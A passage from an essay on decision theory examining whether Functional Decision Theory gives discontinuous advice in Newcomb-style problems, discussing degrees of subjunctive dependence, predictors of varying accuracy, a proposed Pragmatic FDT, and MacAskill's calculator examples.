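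The causal line is also a little vague, because a choice takes time and nobody can say exactly when it happens. This matters less for CDT, since few decisions depend on a machine that reads your brain in the middle of a choice. For FDT, the borderline cases may include most of the predictors we are likely to meet, who have some understanding of how you think but can't simulate you. Even the predictor in the standard Newcomb problem has only a model of you. If FDT gave no verdict in any of these cases, it would be much less useful as a guide to action, even if its advice never changed suddenly.

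An agent in a borderline case still has to take one box or two. One possible rule draws on *challenging the unawareness argument with third actions*, a post about people whose beliefs are too unsettled for a single set of probabilities. It calls an act "nowhere-optimal" if the act isn't the best available under any of the probability functions that represent your beliefs. You could apply the same test to the different ways of drawing the line around subjunctive dependence. Taking neither box fails, because two-boxing is better wherever you draw the line. But the test doesn't rule out one-boxing or two-boxing, because one-boxing is best if the predictor's model counts as your algorithm and two-boxing is best if it doesn't.

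Comparing the stakes favours one-boxing but doesn't settle the matter. If you one-box when there is no dependence, you lose $1,000, and if you two-box when there is, you lose $979,000 in expectation. Giving equal weight to both ways of drawing the line puts one-boxing ahead by $489,000. However, this treats the question of whether there is dependence as having an unknown answer, when it has none. It also requires weights, and since any weight above 1 in 980 favours one-boxing, the advice in many borderline cases would depend on whether a very small weight fell just above or just below that threshold.

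## Can dependence on your decision come in degrees?

FDT's defenders can avoid a jump in value if a prediction can depend on your algorithm a little, and then a little more. Let d be the degree of dependence, which we can write with MacAskill's symbol for FDT's probabilities:

d = P(box full † one-box) − P(box full † two-box)

As in the earlier calculation with q, one-boxing is better by $1,000,000d − $1,000. The value of d is 0 for a predictor who only tests you for S, and 0.98 for one who runs a full simulation and errs 1% of the time. Finding d is harder for predictors between these two.

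### A predictor who knows only your nationality

In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, MacAskill supposes that Scots tend to one-box and the English tend to two-box. A predictor who knows only whether you are Scottish or English can then do better than chance, which is all a Newcomb problem requires. MacAskill argues that if FDT recommends two-boxing against this predictor, it loses much of its motivation, because the case for one-boxing never seemed to depend on how the predictor worked.

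One commenter under the essay thought the predictor's method does matter, because it determines how easily you can make the predictor wrong. If you are a Scot and you two-box, a predictor who went by nationality will still have expected you to one-box, while one who simulated you would have expected you to two-box.

Demski doubted that anyone should want to one-box against such a weak predictor, but suggested that there might still be some dependence under FDT. Say you are Scottish, 10% of Scots grew up reading a particular fairy tale, and this is connected with why you two-box. If your algorithm's output were "one-box", those 10% might one-box too. Demski thought this might not be enough to change the prediction.

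Whether it is enough depends on how the predictor uses her statistics. Suppose that 70% of Scots one-box if the readers of the fairy tale two-box, and 80% do if the readers one-box. A predictor who goes by what most Scots do will fill the box either way, so d is 0 and you should two-box. If she instead fills the box with a probability equal to the share of Scots who one-box, d is 0.1 and one-boxing is better by $99,000. If the two shares were 45% and 55%, a predictor who goes by the majority would fill the box only if the readers one-boxed, so d would be 1. Value can therefore jump here too, but only because the predictor follows a majority rule, and FDT's defenders can cite that rule as the explanation.

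A commenter under Bentham's Bulldog's essay compared this kind of problem to deciding whether to vote. You have to estimate how many similar voters' decisions are correlated with yours. That may be hard, but the commenter thought the difficulty came from the world and not from the decision theory.

I'm not sure that Demski's 10% is something you could find out by studying Scots, though.

Like S, the fairy tale came before your choice and made several people more likely to choose the same way. A different output from your algorithm would not change who had read the tale. The other readers' choices depend on your decision only if the tale left them with your algorithm, or enough of it. A survey could not establish that, because it could show only that they usually two-box.

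A commenter on Heighn's 2021 defence of FDT accepted that dependence can be partial, writing that if the predictor is imperfect, her predictions might depend only partly on your decision, or not at all, and that FDT's advice changes below some degree of dependence. Such a cut-off is harmless if it falls where the two acts are equally good. But you can't infer the degree of dependence from a predictor's accuracy. For example, predictions made by testing for S are 99% accurate but don't depend on your decision at all (d = 0).

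### What could measure it?

The obvious measure of dependence is conditional probability, where you compare how likely the box is to be full given that your algorithm one-boxes with how likely it is given that your algorithm two-boxes. This measure comes in degrees, and you can estimate it from records of past players, but it is 0.98 for both the test for S and the simulation. Bentham's Bulldog points out that if FDT used this measure, it would have to recommend not smoking in the lesion case, as EDT does.

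The alternative is to measure how similar two algorithms are. Bentham's Bulldog argues that the measure must ignore irrelevant similarities, such as you and your twin making similar jokes, and that it can't just be how often you and your twin make the same decision. Nobody has said what it should be instead.

A commenter answered with the example of quicksort and bubble sort, two programs that sort a list by different steps but provably always give the same result. A version of quicksort that swaps two numbers at the end one time in a hundred would still be very similar to bubble sort. This helps with a predictor who runs your whole algorithm on a faulty machine, since you can work out d from how often the machine fails. Another commenter replied that this falls far short of what FDT needs, which is a way to tell when one algorithm's output depends on another's even though they sometimes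 disagree and neither contains the other. The faulty version of quicksort contains a working one, but a predictor's weighted list of your considerations doesn't contain a working copy of you.

Proof is another possible link between algorithms. In *Cheating Death in Damascus*, Levinstein and Soares argue that because you control your own algorithm, you also control the one your twin implements. A commenter on LessWrong showed how an agent might establish this in a prisoner's dilemma. If your twin's program is the same as yours except that it swaps capital and small letters, you can assume that your program cooperates and prove that his does too. No such proof connects your choice to a lesion, so this is an alternative to correlation. But either there is a proof or there isn't, so dependence is again all or nothing.

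Probabilities for mathematical claims that you can't yet prove might give FDT a measure of dependence that comes in degrees. Demski considered logical induction, a method of assigning such probabilities, significant progress. But he wrote in 2019 that it had so far produced only a kind of conditional probability that was closer in spirit to EDT and agreed with FDT in some problems but not in general.

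### Two methods that always agree

Bentham's Bulldog also gives an example in which FDT seems to treat two equally accurate methods of prediction differently. A gene correlates 99.9% with two-boxing, but two-boxing does not cause it. The opaque box holds either $3,000 or nothing, and the other box holds $1,000. One predictor tests you for the gene and puts in the $3,000 if you lack it. Another runs a 99.9% accurate simulation of you and puts in the $3,000 if the simulation one-boxes. The simulation is wrong about exactly those people whose gene doesn't match their choice, so the two methods always give the same prediction.

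According to Bentham's Bulldog, FDT recommends two-boxing when the predictor uses the gene test and one-boxing when it uses the simulation. By FDT's calculation, one-boxing is worth $1,000 less than two-boxing in the first case and $1,994 more in the second. These differing recommendations violate a principle that Bentham's Bulldog calls "equivalent predictions": if two methods always make the same predictions, your choice shouldn't depend on which one the predictor used.

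Bentham's Bulldog finds the principle very obvious, because anyone who knows the result of one method also knows the result of the other. In support, Bentham's Bulldog imagines a predictor that uses both methods. Each method sends a signal, and the first signal to arrive determines how much money goes into the box. Since the signals always match, it surely can't matter which one arrives first.

Several commenters replied that FDT two-boxes in both cases, because your gene determines the prediction whatever you choose. Suppose you have the gene. If you one-box, your gene and your choice don't match, so the simulation must have wrongly predicted two-boxing. If you two-box, they match, so the simulation correctly predicted two-boxing.

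This is correct if the simulation's errors would match the gene regardless of your algorithm's output. But such a simulation would report two-boxing for people with the gene even if their algorithms one-boxed, so it would just be testing for the gene. The match might instead hold only among the people who have actually played. In that case, a different output from your algorithm would have changed the simulation's result and broken the pattern. FDT would then one-box against the simulation and violate the principle, as Bentham's Bulldog intended.

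A defender of FDT can reject the principle because, she can say, two methods that always agree might have disagreed if your output had been different. In the race between the signals, this commits her to one-boxing even in some cases where the simulation's signal will probably lose. If that signal has probability w of arriving first, d is 0.998w and one-boxing is better by $2,994w − $1,000, so she should one-box if w is more than about a third, even though both signals carry the same message. Many people will find that hard to accept. Dependence does at least come in degrees here without any difficulty, because chance decides between two methods that FDT can classify. A rough model of you is different, since it isn't sometimes a gene test and sometimes a simulation.

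### Pragmatic FDT

A LessWrong post of July 3, 2026, four days after Bentham's Bulldog's essay, proposed a modified theory, Pragmatic FDT, that doesn't try to define when two algorithms are the same. An agent who follows it starts with what CDT recommends and then looks for a mapping between her own behaviour and the predictor's. Let f be the function from her situation to her choice, and g the function from the predictor's information to the prediction. A mapping relabels the inputs with a function α and the outputs with a function β, so that g(α(x)) = β(f(x)) for every situation x it covers. The mapping can leave out some situations and treat every way of taking two boxes as the same output.

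The agent uses a mapping only if she has checked that it probably holds and she can gain by acting on it. She may be able to check it with a formal proof in a simple problem, but may need experience and common sense in a realistic one. If she finds no such mapping, she follows CDT. If the predictor simulates her, she can map her choice to the simulation's, so she one-boxes. If the predictor uses the gene test, she two-boxes, because she would have to see the gene change with her decision to confirm a mapping. She smokes in the lesion case for the same reason.

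The post's author thinks the situation is even worse than MacAskill feared, because the advice can switch more than once as the predictor improves:

| Who makes the prediction | Is there a mapping to use? | Advice | Likely result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone who knows only that you are Scottish | No, because your choice doesn't affect your nationality | Two-box | $1,001,000 |
| A shrewd human | There is a real link, but a limited one | Usually two-box | $1,000 |
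| A simulator | Yes, from your choice to the simulation's | One-box | $1,000,000 |
| A simulator, when you can tell whether you are simulated | Yes, and you can one-box only in the simulation | Two-box in reality | $1,001,000 |

Against the shrewd human, you would like to convey that you will one-box if she is perceptive enough to see it, and two-box otherwise. The author thinks this is difficult unless you know each other well. In the last row, the simulation is no longer a good predictor, because it is wrong about every agent who can detect it. That case departs from the usual statement of Newcomb's problem.

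The advice about the shrewd human is hard to justify at these stakes. If your algorithm's output would change the probability of a full box by just one percentage point, the expected value of one-boxing is $9,000 higher than that of two-boxing. Two-boxing makes sense only if you expect to fool her or if the link between your algorithm's output and her prediction is too weak to count. But if a weak link counts for nothing until it passes some test, the value of one-boxing jumps when it passes.

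Pragmatic FDT therefore justifies the jump more than it removes it. It accepts the switches and says that they occur just where a usable mapping appears or changes. This explains well the difference between a gene test and a simulation, but not the difference between two rough models when one barely passes the agent's test and the other barely fails. If the agent weighted each mapping by her probability that it holds, only her estimates would change smoothly.

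A defender could try to define a degree of dependence from the mapping itself. They could vary the size of the prize, the wording of the offer and so on, and check how often the predictor's model changes its answer when you change yours. Whether you have S would stay the same across these variations, so the test for S would score zero, however well it predicts people's choices in the original problem. A good model of you would score highly, and a rough one somewhere in between. This is more promising than counting correct predictions, but the score would depend on which variations the defender chose and how much weight they gave each. It also wouldn't directly show what the model would have predicted if your output in the original problem had been different.

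Pragmatic FDT leaves much of this to human judgement, and its author worries that this might be cheating. A definition of fairness wouldn't be formal, for example, if one of its steps was to ask a person what is fair. The author's answer is that people are only detecting facts about the world that a sufficiently capable algorithm could also discover, such as that a driver can read your expression. This answer works when the disputed fact is whether the predictor runs a simulation, but not when two people know everything about her method and disagree about whether it counts. The author also accepts that agents who differ in their ability to find mappings may legitimately decide differently. Two people facing the same predictor could then get different advice because one of them is better at mathematics.

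### The two calculators

MacAskill's objection about discontinuities is easy to confuse with his separate objection that no fact settles which algorithm a process is running. In *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*, he compares an ordinary calculator with a foreign one that shows a minus sign exactly when an ordinary one wouldn't. Asked for 2 + 2, it shows −4. If the minus sign has its usual meaning, the foreign calculator is running a different algorithm, which adds the numbers and then makes the answer negative. But if people in that country use the sign for positive numbers, it is running the same algorithm in a different notation. MacAskill thinks the choice between these interpretations is arbitrary, and that the same is true of a predictor's simulation of you.

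Heighn replied in 2021 that the calculators run different algorithms that both depend on a third, which finds the correct sum. Pragmatic FDT treats the two as equivalent because you can match their outputs by adding or removing a minus sign. These replies disagree about whether the algorithms are the same, but on either view, both displays would have been different if the sum had been different. A predictor could likewise simulate you on a machine that prints "two-box" whenever you would one-box. If she knows this and fills the box when she sees "two-box", d is the same as for an ordinary simulation. So FDT doesn't need a fact about whether two algorithms are the same, at least in cases like these.

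MacAskill's stronger argument is that there may be too many matches. On most accounts of computation, a physical process runs many algorithms at once, so part of the US economy might run the same one as you. A different output from you would then mean a different economy, even though the economy is clearly irrelevant to your choice of boxes. Pragmatic FDT replies that nobody has proposed a plausible mapping between a brain and the economy that an agent could use. This gives the agent a reason to ignore such matches, but it doesn't explain which matches are real.

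If MacAskill is right that there is no fact about whether two physical processes run the same algorithm, then FDT has no verdict on the simulation at the end of his series of cases, so there is no jump. If relabelling solves the problem of the calculators, FDT does have a verdict on the simulation, and a jump is still possible. The foreign calculator matches the ordinary one perfectly once you allow for the sign, so the example can't show how FDT should treat a partial match.

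A calculator that rounds to the nearest ten is a better test. For 6288 + 1048, which is 7336, it shows 7340. It would show the same if the sum were 7337, but not if it were 7346, so how much its display depends on the sum varies with the alternative you consider. Newcomb's problem is simpler in this respect, because your algorithm has only two outputs. But the calculator adds the numbers before rounding, whereas a predictor with a rough model of you may never work through your decision.
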